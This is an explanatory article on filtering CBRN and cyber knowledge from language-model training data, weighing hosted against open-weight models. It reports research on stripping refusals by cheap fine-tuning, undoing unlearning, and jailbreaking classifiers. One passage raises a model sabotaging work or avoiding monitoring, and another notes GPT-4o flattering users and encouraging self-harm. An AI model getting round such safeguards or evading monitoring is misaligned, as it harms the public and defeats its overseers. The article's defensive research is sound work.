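# Filtering hazardous knowledge out of AI training data: how the case against it differs for hosted and open-weight models

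## What hazard filtering is, and what changes when a model's weights are released

Hazard filtering is the removal of text about a dangerous subject from a language model's training data, so that the model does not learn that subject. The subjects are mostly chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons and offensive cybersecurity. Developers fear uplift, which is an improvement in someone's chance of carrying out a harmful task. However, much of the text is dual-use. A study of how a flu virus becomes transmissible through the air is useful to a vaccine laboratory and could also be useful to someone planning an outbreak, and filtering it out withholds it from both. Some developers run their models only on their own servers, where they can see what users ask, while others publish their models for anyone to download. Much of the disagreement over whether filtering is worthwhile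 depends on that difference.

### How a language model acquires knowledge

A language model's parameters, or weights, are a very large set of numbers that hold everything the model has retained from training. Developers set them in stages. During pretraining, the first and most expensive stage, the model processes an enormous amount of text, much of it from the web, and the training program adjusts the weights to make the model better at predicting the next token (a word or a piece of one). According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), this stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. It produces a base model, which has absorbed a broad range of facts but does not yet behave like an assistant. Post-training turns the base model into an assistant by training it further on a smaller, narrower set of examples (fine-tuning) and by rewarding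 good answers. Refusal training, which teaches a model to decline harmful requests, is part of post-training.

Many developers now add a phase called midtraining between pretraining and post-training. The term has no standard definition, but *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) uses it for any phase between the two in which developers add more specialised material, such as code and mathematics, to the general text. This phase is typically shorter than pretraining and longer than fine-tuning. *Mid-Training of Large Language Models* (Mo, Shi and colleagues, 2025) explains that developers use it to improve data quality late in training and to lengthen the passages a model can handle. Midtraining data can contain a high concentration of scientific text, so hazardous knowledge can still enter the model at this stage if developers filter only the pretraining data.

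Most of a model's core knowledge seems to come from pretraining, and it is hard to remove afterwards. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) cites a series of experiments for both points. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) makes the stronger claim that pretraining gives models capabilities more or less indiscriminately, and post-training only draws them out in a usable form. If that is right, a model that refuses to explain how to culture a pathogen may still hold the explanation in its weights.

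### Where filtering acts

A filter sorts documents before the model trains on them. Companies that filter have published little about their methods, so the clearest worked example is *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), which targeted biology that could be relevant to weapons. Its full design has two steps. The first checks each document against a list of keywords that a language model compiled from 24,453 documents on the subject. The list has about 6,000 terms, according to a plainer account, also titled *Deep Ignorance*, from EleutherAI, the laboratory that led the work. Documents with fewer than two of these terms, about 92% of the pretraining documents, go straight into the training data. The rest go to a classifier, a small separate model that estimates from the whole text whether a document really deals with the target subject or only shares its vocabulary, as harmless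 medical writing often does when it uses the word "pathogen". Developers then remove documents that score above a threshold.

The team also tried the keyword list alone, which removed 8.42% of the pretraining documents and 9.36% of the midtraining documents. When they added the classifier for the midtraining data, the share of midtraining documents removed fell to 4.96%. They replaced the removed documents with ones that the keyword list had flagged but the classifier had cleared, so the model still trained on roughly as much science as before. The classifier added less than 1% to the computation used in training.

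Any such filter lets some hazardous text through and discards some harmless text. A stricter threshold reduces the first error but increases the second. Rathi and Radford tried to improve this tradeoff by filtering single tokens instead of whole documents, reasoning that a hazardous passage often appears in an otherwise ordinary page. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. In one variant, the model could read the flagged tokens but was not trained to predict them. In the other, a blank placeholder replaced them.

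Neither method affects in-context knowledge, which is information a model receives in a prompt or looks up while working. A filtered model can still use a virology paper that someone pastes into the prompt.

### Hosted models, open-weight models and the forms in between

A hosted model runs on its developer's servers, and users reach it through an app or an API, which lets other software send it requests. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and alter. People often call such models "open source", but the developer usually withholds the training data and code, and sometimes adds restrictions to the licence.

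Several arrangements fall between hosting a model and releasing its weights openly. A developer can offer hosted fine-tuning, where customers train their own version of a model without receiving the weights. It can limit downloads to approved applicants. It can also release the model in stages. In 2019, OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2, an early language model, over fears of misuse (Axios, *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model*, 2026), and published it later that year. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* proposes a longer sequence that starts with a limited group of API users, widens to monitored general use, and reaches open weights only if the evidence from each stage supports the next. The Chinese developer Z.AI followed a similar order with GLM-5.3 in 2026. Other schemes would keep part of a model on the developer's server or tie the model to particular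 hardware, but Casper and colleagues doubt that these are practical for large models yet.

Cloud companies also serve open-weight models to customers who don't want to run them, and these hosts can log requests and block some of them. *The Open-Weight Problem* (Kim, 2026) treats this as a possible exception to the rule that nobody monitors open models. The exception may matter more for the largest models, since few people own the hardware to run one. But someone who wants to avoid monitoring can rent computing power and run the model themselves, or run a smaller model at home.

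### Which protections survive

In *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*, the UK AI Security Institute distinguishes three kinds of protection: those built into the model, separate software around it, and procedures such as identity checks. Filtering, refusal training and unlearning (further training meant to suppress knowledge a model already has) are built into the model, so they are released with its weights. Classifiers, monitoring, account bans and identity checks are deployment safeguards, which work only while the developer runs the model.

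| Protection | On a hosted model | Once someone holds the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard filtering | Limits what the model can reveal from memory | Still works, until someone supplies the missing knowledge by further training or in the prompt |
| Refusal training | Stops ordinary requests; skilled prompting can get round it | Present in the file, but cheap to remove |
| Unlearning | Suppresses the knowledge for most users | Present in the file, but further training tends to bring the knowledge back |
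| Input and output classifiers | Block many dangerous requests and answers | Optional: whoever runs the model can leave them out |
| Monitoring | Shows the developer patterns of misuse | Gone, unless a third-party host does it |
| Account bans | Cut off a known abuser | Gone: there is no account to close |
| Identity checks | Can restrict the service, or its riskier functions, to known users | Can restrict a gated download, but not what becomes of the copy |
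| Later patches | Reach every user at once | Reach only those who choose to install them |

Refusal training is the most familiar built-in protection, but it is weak in open-weight models. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) collects the older results on removing it. One team undid the safety training of Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 2-Chat for under $200 of computing, and another needed only about a hundred examples. Newer models appear to have the same problem. Thinking Machines, which publishes open weights itself, said in 2026 that refusals cannot count as a durable safeguard. Casper and colleagues report that thousands of modified text models with their safeguards disabled are already in circulation, so not every user has to remove the safeguards themselves.

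Unlearning tries to remove the knowledge itself from a trained model. It once looked promising, but it has a poor record against adversarial fine-tuning, in which someone trains a released model further to strip its safeguards or restore knowledge it lacks. Inventors of unlearning methods have often reported that their methods withstand thousands of training steps (small updates to the weights). Casper and colleagues found that when other researchers attacked the same methods, the best withstood several hundred. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) cites a case where fine-tuning on ten unrelated examples was enough to undo the unlearning. Unlearning is probably this fragile because it mostly hides knowledge, which further training can recover.

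A filtered model has much less hazardous knowledge to recover, so an attacker has to teach it the subject, which takes suitable documents as well as computing time. This makes filtering more tamper-resistant, meaning that it takes more data, computing and skill to undo once someone has the weights. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors, calls data filtering "currently the safeguard hardest to strip out after release". That judgment is based largely on *Deep Ignorance*, and Stephen Casper was a lead writer of both, so it is not fully independent. But Rathi and Radford, working separately and on medical text, also found filtering about ten times as robust to adversarial fine-tuning as a leading unlearning method. The ranking looks sound, but the absolute level of protection is less certain, given what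 happened to the early claims for unlearning.

The safeguards in the table's hosted column can also fail. Attackers keep finding jailbreaks, prompts written to get around a safeguard, even against dedicated systems such as Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers. Researchers have also removed a closed model's refusals through the developer's own fine-tuning service. The developer can inspect the training data that customers submit and shut the service off, although customers have ways to disguise harmful data. Unlike a publisher of weights, a host has the chance to notice a failure and respond.

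### Why a release cannot be recalled

A developer can replace a hosted model after release, but it cannot replace copies of the weights that other people have downloaded. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a hosted model, and outside testing then found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the previous version. In August it published the weights of gpt-oss-120b. Casper and colleagues counted more than 3 million downloads of that model a month from Hugging Face, the main public library of models, and OpenAI cannot replace those copies.

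A model library can take a file down, which deters casual users and slows the model's spread. A developer can also make a flawed model fall out of use sooner by offering a better one. But anyone who kept a copy can keep using it or upload it somewhere else. Companies that have built the model into their products also inherit its faults, and a correction helps only if they install it. Tse and colleagues describe release as one-directional because a developer can open a closed model at any time but can never reverse the release.

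Developers must choose what to filter before training begins, when nobody has yet measured what the finished model can do. If the filter misses something, they may have to retrain from scratch. A developer that hosts its model can put a classifier in front of it while deciding what to do. A developer planning an open release can still withhold the weights if it discovers the gap during a staged rollout. After the weights are published, it has no remedy, and the filter has to withstand attacks invented after release.

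A hosted model's extra protections last only as long as its weights stay secret. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* identified no confirmed, publicly documented theft of a model's weights as of December 2025, but warned that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most capable attackers. People can also copy some of a hosted model's abilities without stealing its weights, through distillation, which means training another model on its outputs.

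Since a release is permanent, developers try to estimate beforehand its marginal risk, which is the risk it adds beyond what existing models and other sources already make possible. A model no more dangerous than those already on Hugging Face adds little, although small additions can accumulate over many releases. The Singapore document places open models 3 to 12 months behind the closed frontier, depending on the capability. For cyber capabilities, the UK AI Security Institute estimates a gap of four to seven months, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. Capabilities that a host now restricts with classifiers and account bans may well be available in a downloadable model next year.

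Filtering removes useful knowledge from both hosted and open-weight models, so a biologist loses the same virology either way. How much safety filtering adds depends on the model's other protections, and open-weight models have far fewer of them.

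## The case against filtering hosted models

Anthropic, which does not release the weights of its Claude models, considered hazard filtering as a protection against chemical and biological weapons and decided not to rely on it. Jerry Wei, who works on preventing misuse at the company, gave its reasons in a post on X in early 2026. The post is short and contains no measurements, but companies rarely explain such decisions publicly. Stella Biderman, who leads EleutherAI, complained in Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025) that AI companies reveal very little about their pretraining, partly for competitive reasons and partly over copyright worries.

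### Anthropic's reasons

Wei finds the goal of filtering appealing. A model that knew little about weapons would have little to reveal, so jailbreaks and stolen weights would matter much less. He says other safeguards rarely offer this benefit. His objections are about whether a developer can produce such a model and how much else the model would lose.

When Anthropic removed only text directly about chemical and biological weapons, its models became only slightly less capable in those areas. Wei doesn't explain why, but a plausible reason is that much of what a weapons project needs is ordinary laboratory science, which such a narrow filter leaves in place. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) lists genetic engineering, virology and synthetic biology among the subjects that models learn from papers, books and online discussions. A model that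 has learned these subjects may be able to work out some of what the filter removed.

Broader filtering gave mixed results. Wei thinks more research could have improved them, but that this would probably have required removing a very wide range of biology and chemistry, making the models much less useful to scientists. Some of those scientists already depend on Claude. Benchling uses it to help researchers structure their data, and Biomni uses it to speed up bioinformatics, the computational analysis of biological data. Wei says it is unclear whether the lower weapons risk would be worth the loss to the life sciences.

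Wei also expects filtering to become less effective over time. Models increasingly search the web and read papers while they work, so what they remember from training matters less. Anthropic tried to filter this kind of material too, but the filtering did not give the company enough assurance against misuse. Wei gives no figure for how much a filtered model can regain by looking things up, though other researchers have tried to measure this.

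Together, these points mean that a filter cannot remove much dangerous capability without also removing much legitimate scientific knowledge. Anthropic's alternative is to leave the knowledge in the model and block dangerous uses with classifiers, which Wei considers highly protective and much easier to adapt to new threats. His case against filtering therefore depends heavily on how well the classifiers work.

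### How Constitutional Classifiers work

Anthropic calls its system Constitutional Classifiers, and Wei helped to develop it. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the original method, which begins with a "constitution", a plain-language list of the kinds of content the system should allow or block. For chemical weapons, the allowed content includes explanations of high-school chemistry and the properties of household chemicals, while the blocked content includes how to acquire or purify restricted chemicals.

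The researchers then had a language model without refusal training write example requests and answers for every category. They made more examples by translating and paraphrasing these, and by rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks. They then fine-tuned language models on the examples to distinguish harmful from harmless content, and added a pool of ordinary requests to reduce false alarms.

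The first version used two classifiers. One checked the user's request before Claude answered. The other checked the answer as Claude produced it, because users see the text as it appears. After each token, this classifier estimated how likely the complete answer was to be harmful, and the system cut the answer off if the estimate passed a threshold.

Anthropic first used the classifiers as a standing protection in May 2025, on Claude Opus 4. They initially covered only biological weapons, according to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025). Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections* explains that the company wanted to prevent extended help through the many steps of a weapons project, not to hide single facts that anyone can find, such as the chemical formula for sarin.

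*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the 2026 version, which replaces the separate checks with a classifier that reads the answer together with the request, because an answer can be hard to judge alone. This classifier worked better in testing but needed 50% more computing than the two checks it replaced. The team therefore put a linear probe, which needs much less computing, in front of it as a first check.

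While Claude processes text, each layer of the model produces a long list of intermediate numbers, called activations. The probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results, and converts the total into a probability that the exchange is harmful:

p(harmful) = σ(w · a + b)

Here *a* is the list of activations, *w* and *b* are values the team sets by training on labelled examples, and σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. Claude has already computed the activations to write its answer, so the probe adds almost no work. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on a model with 27 billion parameters would need about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, against roughly 8 billion for a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters. They also average the scores of neighbouring tokens so that one odd word does not stop an answer.

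In a month of real traffic, the probe passed about 5.5% of exchanges to the larger classifier, and the system then combined the two scores with nearly equal weight. A false alarm from the probe usually leads only to a second check, so the team could make the probe very sensitive without making the system refuse many more harmless requests.

### What the classifiers block, and what they cost

The first row of the table contains two different measurements. Sharma and colleagues tested the first version on jailbreak attempts kept out of its training, while Cunningham and colleagues had human testers try to break the newer one.

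| | First version (2025) | Newer version (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | Refused over 95% of jailbreak attempts, against 14% without classifiers | One serious bypass in about 198,000 attempts |
| Ordinary traffic refused | 0.38 percentage points more than without classifiers | 0.05% |
| Added computing | 23.7% | About 1% |

The figure of about 1% comes from Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* and assumes that the system guards Claude Opus 4. A serious bypass here means getting answers to more than five of eight test questions, each with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. Testers have found at least partial bypasses for every version.

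The newer version improves on the older one, but by somewhat less than it appears from the table. Cunningham and colleagues also tested a rebuilt system with the older design, which refused only 0.073% of traffic, so most of the fall in refusals came before the new design. Testers found 13 serious bypasses of the rebuilt system in 695,000 attempts. They found one in 198,000 attempts on the newer version, where the same rate would have produced about four. Luck could explain part of this difference because the counts are so low. The reduction in computation is much clearer, and it weakens one practical objection to using classifiers everywhere.

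Anthropic also has evidence for Wei's claim that classifiers are easy to update. Its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes a test with about 16,000 prompts from earlier attempts to break the system. Anthropic divided the prompts by date, had a language model generate variations on the earlier half, and trained a classifier on the variations. On the later half, the success rate of attacks fell from 11% to 0.53%. Building the new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes and evaluating it took one or two hours, although deploying it could take days. Correcting a pretraining filter, by contrast, can require retraining the model.

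However, classifiers also withhold useful knowledge, and the average refusal rate doesn't show which users are most affected. After the same retraining, the classifier wrongly blocked 21.5% of harmless questions on some specialised test sets, including one of graduate-level biology, up from 17.9%. Few users ask such questions, so a system can refuse a tiny fraction of all traffic and still seriously hinder biologists. Anthropic expected training on more examples of harmless advanced biology to reduce the problem.

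A developer can lift classifier blocks for particular users. Anthropic lifts certain blocks for some organisations after checking that they are legitimate, have basic security and have followed its usage policy. It continues to monitor them and can turn the classifiers back on. A vaccine laboratory with such an exemption can use the model's full knowledge of virology. Filtering doesn't allow exemptions like this, because the model never learned the filtered material.

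### Whether a good classifier makes filtering unnecessary

In the online discussion of Wei's post, one participant turned his point about tools into a more general argument, which would apply even to a perfect filter. With one implicit step added, it runs:

1. Suppose that a filter leaves no trace of the dangerous knowledge in a model's weights, costs nothing in useful knowledge, and withstands both fine-tuning and clever prompting.
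2. The model can still obtain the knowledge by searching the web, using other tools and reasoning about what it finds.
3. To prevent misuse, the developer therefore needs something that works at the time of use, such as a classifier or training that stops the model from using its tools this way.
4. Whatever stops the model from passing on dangerous knowledge it has looked up will also stop it from passing on dangerous knowledge it remembers.
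5. A developer that has such a safeguard does not need the filter.

This argument is strong because it assumes filtering is as technically successful as its supporters could hope. Another participant thought that a sufficiently capable model might not even need to search, since people worked out how to make existing weapons and a model could in principle do the same.

The argument is weakest in the step to its conclusion, which treats safeguards as either working or not, even though real safeguards stop only some attempts. Let *q* be the chance that an attacker gets past the safeguards at the time of use, and *r* the chance that a filtered model then provides the help an unfiltered one would have provided. The chance of successful misuse is *q* without the filter and *q* × *r* with it. If *q* were 5% and *r* were 60% (invented numbers), the filter would reduce the chance of misuse from 5%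 to 3%. The filter adds nothing only if the safeguards never fail (*q* = 0) or looking things up fully replaces what the filter removed (*r* = 100%).

In its 2025 safeguards report, Anthropic expected highly effective jailbreaks to be publicly available on as many as one day in every five to ten. These gaps are probably less useful to an attacker than they sound, because Anthropic believes a weapons project would need guidance over weeks or months. Jailbreaks can also make a model's answers worse. Two that Cunningham and colleagues tried reduced Claude Opus 4's score on a graduate-level science test from 74% to 49% and 32%. These are reasons to think that *q* is small, but the argument works only if *q* is almost zero.

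Anthropic's practice also counts against the idea that one good safeguard makes the others unnecessary. Sharma and colleagues compare their classifiers to slices of Swiss cheese, where each slice has holes but a stack lets little through. For Claude Opus 4, Anthropic kept refusal training and added slower checks on past conversations, rewards of up to $26,000 for reporting jailbreaks, and contractors who watch black markets for new ones. If a good classifier made filtering redundant, it would seem to make refusal training redundant too.

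The argument is stronger when it compares the filter's benefit with the useful knowledge it removes. If the safeguards improve until *q* is 0.5%, the same filter reduces the chance of misuse by 0.2 percentage points instead of 2, but removes just as much useful science. The filter and the classifier may also fail together, because someone who has got past the classifier can probably ask the model to search the web as well, which pushes *r* towards 100%. So a filter on a hosted model with web access and good classifiers can still help, but it is worthwhile only if it removes little useful knowledge. Refusal training is easier to justify as an extra layer because it does not remove knowledge that legitimate users need.

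### How much Anthropic's experience proves

Kyle O'Brien, *Deep Ignorance*'s lead author, disputed in his reply to Wei whether a filter can be that cheap. He welcomed the account but thought the field needed more evidence before turning for or against filtering. He asked whether Anthropic had run the experiments or extrapolated from simpler ones, and whether the filter was a simple keyword list or had several stages, as his own did.

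O'Brien also asked whether Anthropic had replaced the documents it removed. In his work, replacing them with extra general biology restored most of the harmless knowledge that the model would otherwise have lost. If Anthropic only deleted documents, its results may overstate how much harmless knowledge a model loses through filtering. He also asked whether the company had tried to repair any damage by fine-tuning the model on safe material, and how the loss of dangerous capability compared with the loss in neighbouring subjects.

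O'Brien and Wei may disagree largely because they judge filtering by different standards. O'Brien's filtered 7-billion-parameter models scored close to random guessing on WMDP, a multiple-choice test that serves as a proxy for hazardous knowledge, while their scores on ordinary biology questions hardly changed. Wei's standard was whether a model would be truly unhelpful to someone working on a weapon, including when the model could use tools. A filter could meet O'Brien's standard but not Wei's, so both could be right about the facts.

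Two of Wei's main claims are also predictions: that tools will make remembered knowledge less important, and that a more effective filter would have had to remove a very broad range of science. Both seem reasonable, but without the underlying experiments it is hard to say how confident to be in them. Other participants in the discussion noticed that Anthropic's researchers had sounded more optimistic a few months earlier, and Wei did not say what had changed. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker et al., 2025) had reported a useful reduction in harmful capabilities, with beneficial ones preserved.

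The best public evidence on scale indicates that filtering becomes more effective as models grow, contrary to the suggestion that it will matter less because larger models are better at inferring missing knowledge from what they do know. Rathi and Radford found this trend in models spanning a hundredfold range of sizes. For the largest, they estimated that token filtering caused a 7,000-fold slowdown on the target subject, measured in training compute. But they filtered medicine as a whole, which is closer to the broad filtering that Wei considers too expensive. Their result does not show that a narrow weapons filter would work, and their models were much smaller than Claude.

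Gathering more evidence would not be very expensive by industry standards. One participant estimated that training a model with 6 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens costs about $20,000. O'Brien said EleutherAI and Geodesic Research wanted to study how filtering changes with scale but lacked the computing power. He hoped Anthropic would publish its results if it had already done this work.

O'Brien also proposed that a host could escape the dilemma by training a filtered model for general use, which he thinks would satisfy more than 99% of users, and then training a copy further on the removed material for registered biologists. Anthropic's exemptions already give vetted users something similar without a second model, but under O'Brien's plan, someone who jailbroke the general model could extract much less hazardous knowledge. The plan's success depends on how many unregistered users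 need the missing knowledge and whether the general model can look it up.

OpenAI seems to have filtered training data for GPT-4o, a hosted model. According to Fortune, Biderman pointed to hints from the company that it had done so. Anthropic's decision therefore doesn't reflect a consensus among companies that host models.

### Whether Anthropic filtered Claude Opus 4

Another participant in the discussion claimed that Anthropic had removed some CBRN material from Claude Opus 4's training data in the hope of keeping the model below the threshold for its stricter AI Safety Level 3 protections. A model crosses that threshold if it can significantly help people with a basic scientific education to obtain, make or use CBRN weapons. If the claim is true, Anthropic has tried filtering on a leading hosted model and found that it was not enough.

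Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for the model neither confirms nor contradicts the claim. Anthropic writes that it cleaned and filtered its training data with several methods, "including deduplication and classification". Classification could refer to filtering out weapons data, but it could equally refer to filtering out spam or poorly written text. Anthropic does not mention removing weapons data when it discusses the model's CBRN capabilities, and it does not list filtering among the model's protections in its safeguards report. Anthropic describes the training data of the later Claude Sonnet 5.5 in similarly general terms.

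Anthropic applied stricter protections to Claude Opus 4 as a precaution because it could not rule out that the model had reached the threshold requiring them. In one trial, participants had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only basic internet resources scored 25% on average, while those who also had Claude Opus 4, with its safeguards removed, scored 63%. That is an uplift of 2.53 times. Anthropic had determined that the risk would remain acceptable below 2.8 times, but it considered the result too close to that level to be reassuring.

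Claude Opus 4 beat human experts on 17 of 33 questions about biological weapons, one fewer than the older Claude Sonnet 3.7, but it was much better than the older model at long practical tasks in virology. A narrow filter could keep knowledge of weapons flat while practical skill rises. These results are weak evidence of such a filter, because Anthropic considers the scores on the weapons questions unreliable and the two models differ in many other ways.

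Even if Anthropic did filter the data, these results are weak evidence of how much the filter removed, because Anthropic has not published a version of Claude Opus 4 trained on unfiltered data for comparison. Participants could also use Claude's research tools, so the trial tested the situation Wei worries about, in which a model can look up what it does not remember.

### Where Wei would still consider filtering

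Wei limits his conclusion to chemical and biological weapons, where the dangerous knowledge is closely tied to valuable science. He would not rule out filtering for other threats, such as filtering out papers on AI control, which is research into keeping a model safe even if it tries to work against its developers. Very few users would miss a model's memory of those papers, so the loss to users, which dominates his argument, almost disappears. The benefit may also be larger. One participant in the discussion pointed out that a model's ability to sabotage work or avoid monitoring depends more on what it can do without outside tools, so the objection about web search is less relevant.

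O'Brien accepts that people can reasonably disagree about filtering biology out of the training data for a model like Claude. He thinks this is only because Anthropic hosts the model and has other safeguards around it, which an open-weight model would lose.

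## The case for filtering open-weight models

In his reply to Wei, O'Brien argued that little stops an attacker from extracting whatever dangerous knowledge an open-weight model contains. He thinks that until someone invents post-training safeguards that survive tampering, developers need ways to keep that knowledge out of their models.

Supporters of filtering argue that teaching an open-weight model hazardous knowledge it never learned takes more work than undoing a model's training to withhold knowledge it already has. Most of them don't claim that filtering makes an open-weight model safe.

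### Safeguards designed for hosted models

EleutherAI releases open-weight models and wants others to keep doing so. In its account of *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues write that part of the problem is that researchers developed the usual safeguards for models behind an API, then tried to retrofit them to open-weight models. People can undo these safeguards by fine-tuning an open-weight model, sometimes by accident.

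NIST (2026), the US standards agency, gave a similar warning when it evaluated GLM-5.2. It found that the model may be harder to jailbreak than other Chinese open-weight models, but did not count this as protection when people host the model themselves.

Unlearning also works better for a developer that keeps the weights. *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* (2026) compared a new unlearning method with older ones and found that none withstood fine-tuning attacks. However, reapplying the new method's changes after an attack lowered the model's score on hazardous biology again, even if the attack had used the hazardous documents themselves. A company that offers hosted fine-tuning could do this cheaply each time a customer trains a model, but a developer that has published its weights cannot, because it has no access to the altered copy.

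Casper and colleagues note that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. They accept that enough fine-tuning on enough data will undo any safeguard, so the realistic aim is to make harmful fine-tuning sufficiently burdensome.

Filtering could matter much more for an open-weight model than for a hosted one. In the earlier hosted example, which used invented numbers, an attacker had a 5% chance of getting past the other safeguards (*q*) and a filtered model had a 60% chance of still providing the help (*r*), so filtering reduced the chance of misuse by 2 percentage points. For someone who runs the model privately, *q* is close to 100%, so the same filter would reduce the chance of misuse by close to 40 points. But *r* is probably higher for an open-weight model, because an attacker can retrain it as well as give it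 documents to read. The case for filtering therefore depends heavily on how much retraining a filtered model can withstand.

### The Deep Ignorance experiment

O'Brien and colleagues released their study in August 2025, revised it in February 2026 and published it at ICLR, a major machine-learning conference. To isolate the effect of filtering, the team trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters and the same design, and varied only the data. Every model trained on 500 billion tokens of web text in pretraining and 50 billion tokens in midtraining. The team repeated a little of the filtered models' data so that they trained on as much text as the unfiltered one.

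The team focused on two versions of its filter. The strong filter used only the keyword list, in both pretraining and midtraining. The weak filter added the classifier in midtraining, which roughly halved the share of documents removed at that stage.

Filtering added less than 1% to the computation used in training. The weak filter added 0.61%. The version that used the most computation, which ran the classifier on both sets of data, added 0.83% and took about a day and a half on 80 Nvidia H100 chips. About 70% of that version's added computation went into building the classifier and the keyword list. Most of that work only has to be done once, so filtering would probably add a smaller percentage to a larger training run.

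The researchers measured hazardous knowledge with the biology part of WMDP, which has roughly 1,200 four-option multiple-choice questions. Experts wrote the questions about subjects close to weapons work but not dangerous in themselves. One question is which viral vector, a virus adapted to carry genes into cells, works efficiently in both dividing and non-dividing cells, which someone developing a gene therapy might also need to know.

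A model can score well on WMDP without knowing much biology. Always choosing the longest answer gets 46% of the questions right, compared with 25% for random guessing. The team therefore made two stricter versions. For the multiple-choice version, it dropped questions that three other models had answered correctly from the options alone, which left 868. For the "cloze" version, with 1,076 questions, it measured the probability the model assigned to each answer separately, so the model could not compare the options.

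| Test | Unfiltered | Strong filter | Weak filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology, multiple-choice | 43.0% | 35.4% | 34.0% |
| WMDP biology, cloze | 36.3% | 24.4% | 26.8% |
| MMLU, a test of 57 academic and professional subjects | 44.9% | 43.2% | 44.8% |
| Average of MMLU and three tests of common sense and reading | 56.1% | 55.5% | 57.9% |

On the cloze version, the filtered models did about as well as random guessing. On the multiple-choice version, they kept at least half of the unfiltered model's lead over guessing. The weak filter reduced that lead from 18 percentage points to 9. Some of the remaining lead may be skill at multiple-choice tests rather than knowledge of biology, but we can't tell how much from these scores. The common summary that filtering reduced hazardous knowledge to chance is therefore accurate only for the cloze version.

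Filtering hardly changed the models' general ability. The strong filter lowered the MMLU score by 1.7 points, and the weak filter barely lowered it. The weak filter's higher average score came almost entirely from LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, so that average is poor evidence that filtering improves a model overall. The researchers were surprised that removing so much data did so little damage, and they concluded that developers should probably worry more about filtering too little than too much.

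They also compared filtering with circuit breaking, which earlier research had found to be the most tamper-resistant post-training safeguard. Circuit breaking trains a model to scramble its internal activations when it processes text on the hazardous subject. Before anyone altered the weights, the two methods performed about equally well. Circuit breaking lowered multiple-choice scores slightly more and worked better against prompts that contained sample questions and answers. Filtering lowered cloze scores slightly more and did better on average against automatically generated jailbreaks. These results give little reason to prefer filtering for a hosted model, whose users can only send prompts.

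### Resistance to further training

Filtering had a much larger advantage once the researchers changed the models' weights. They fine-tuned the models on the hazard-related papers used to build the keyword list, which cover the same material as the test questions. The attack ran for up to 10,000 steps and about 305 million tokens, longer than any comparable attack that the team found in earlier work. The filtered models' scores rose but stayed noticeably below the unfiltered model's. The model protected by circuit breaking returned to about the unfiltered model's score after only a small amount of this training.

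The researchers also fine-tuned the models on ordinary Wikipedia text. This attack requires no dangerous documents, and a company could carry it out unintentionally while adapting a model to its own work. Circuit breaking quickly stopped working, but the filtered models' hazard scores did not change. This may be the best evidence for the proponents' central claim, because training on unrelated text can restore suppressed knowledge but can't supply knowledge the model never had.

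The filtered models resisted tampering best in every test except one. In that test, the researchers directly manipulated the models' internal activations, and the filtered models' scores rose surprisingly high on multiple-choice questions but not on cloze questions. The team suspects that the attack made the models better at taking multiple-choice tests without uncovering any knowledge of biology. Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model made it more resistant to this attack, so a developer can benefit from using both filtering and circuit breaking.

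The team also tested whether teaching the models false biology would work better than filtering alone. They used a language model to rewrite the hazardous papers with errors, some subtle and some obvious, and added the rewritten papers to midtraining. The models then relearned the subject slightly more slowly, but the researchers found no convincing improvement. Training on the false papers often raised the models' scores on the hazard test, perhaps because it made them familiar enough with the subject to guess better.

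O'Brien and colleagues describe filtering as more than ten times as tamper-resistant as earlier post-training safeguards. That comparison deserves some caution because the same team designed both the filter and the attacks. According to *TamperBench* (2026), which introduces a toolkit for checking such claims, studies of tamper resistance also use different attacks and measures, which makes it hard to judge how promising a defence is. The Wikipedia result is more reassuring because it depends less on whether the team found the strongest attack.

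The team calls its result "tamper resistance" rather than "tamper robustness" because it does not expect a filter to withstand unlimited training on good data. It hopes the filter will be enough against people who have little suitable data. Casper, a lead author, made a stronger claim in the University of Oxford's *Study finds filtered data stops openly-available AI models from performing dangerous tasks*, saying that the filtered model "had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities, even after further training attempts". The rising scores contradict the strongest reading of that claim, and O'Brien (2026) has since worried that the study gave too optimistic a picture.

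A newer experiment supports acting during pretraining but makes it less certain how well ordinary filtering works. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered medical documents out of the training data for models with up to about a billion parameters, then measured how many tokens of medical papers each model needed to predict medical text as well as an unfiltered model. The largest filtered model needed about 100,000, whereas O'Brien's models had not caught up with the unfiltered one after 300 million.

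Much of this difference probably comes from what the two teams measured. A model can get better at predicting medical text by learning its style and vocabulary, but the WMDP questions require particular facts. Glarou and Jaggi's models were also much smaller. Even so, the 300-million-token result is not a general measure of how long the effects of filtering last.

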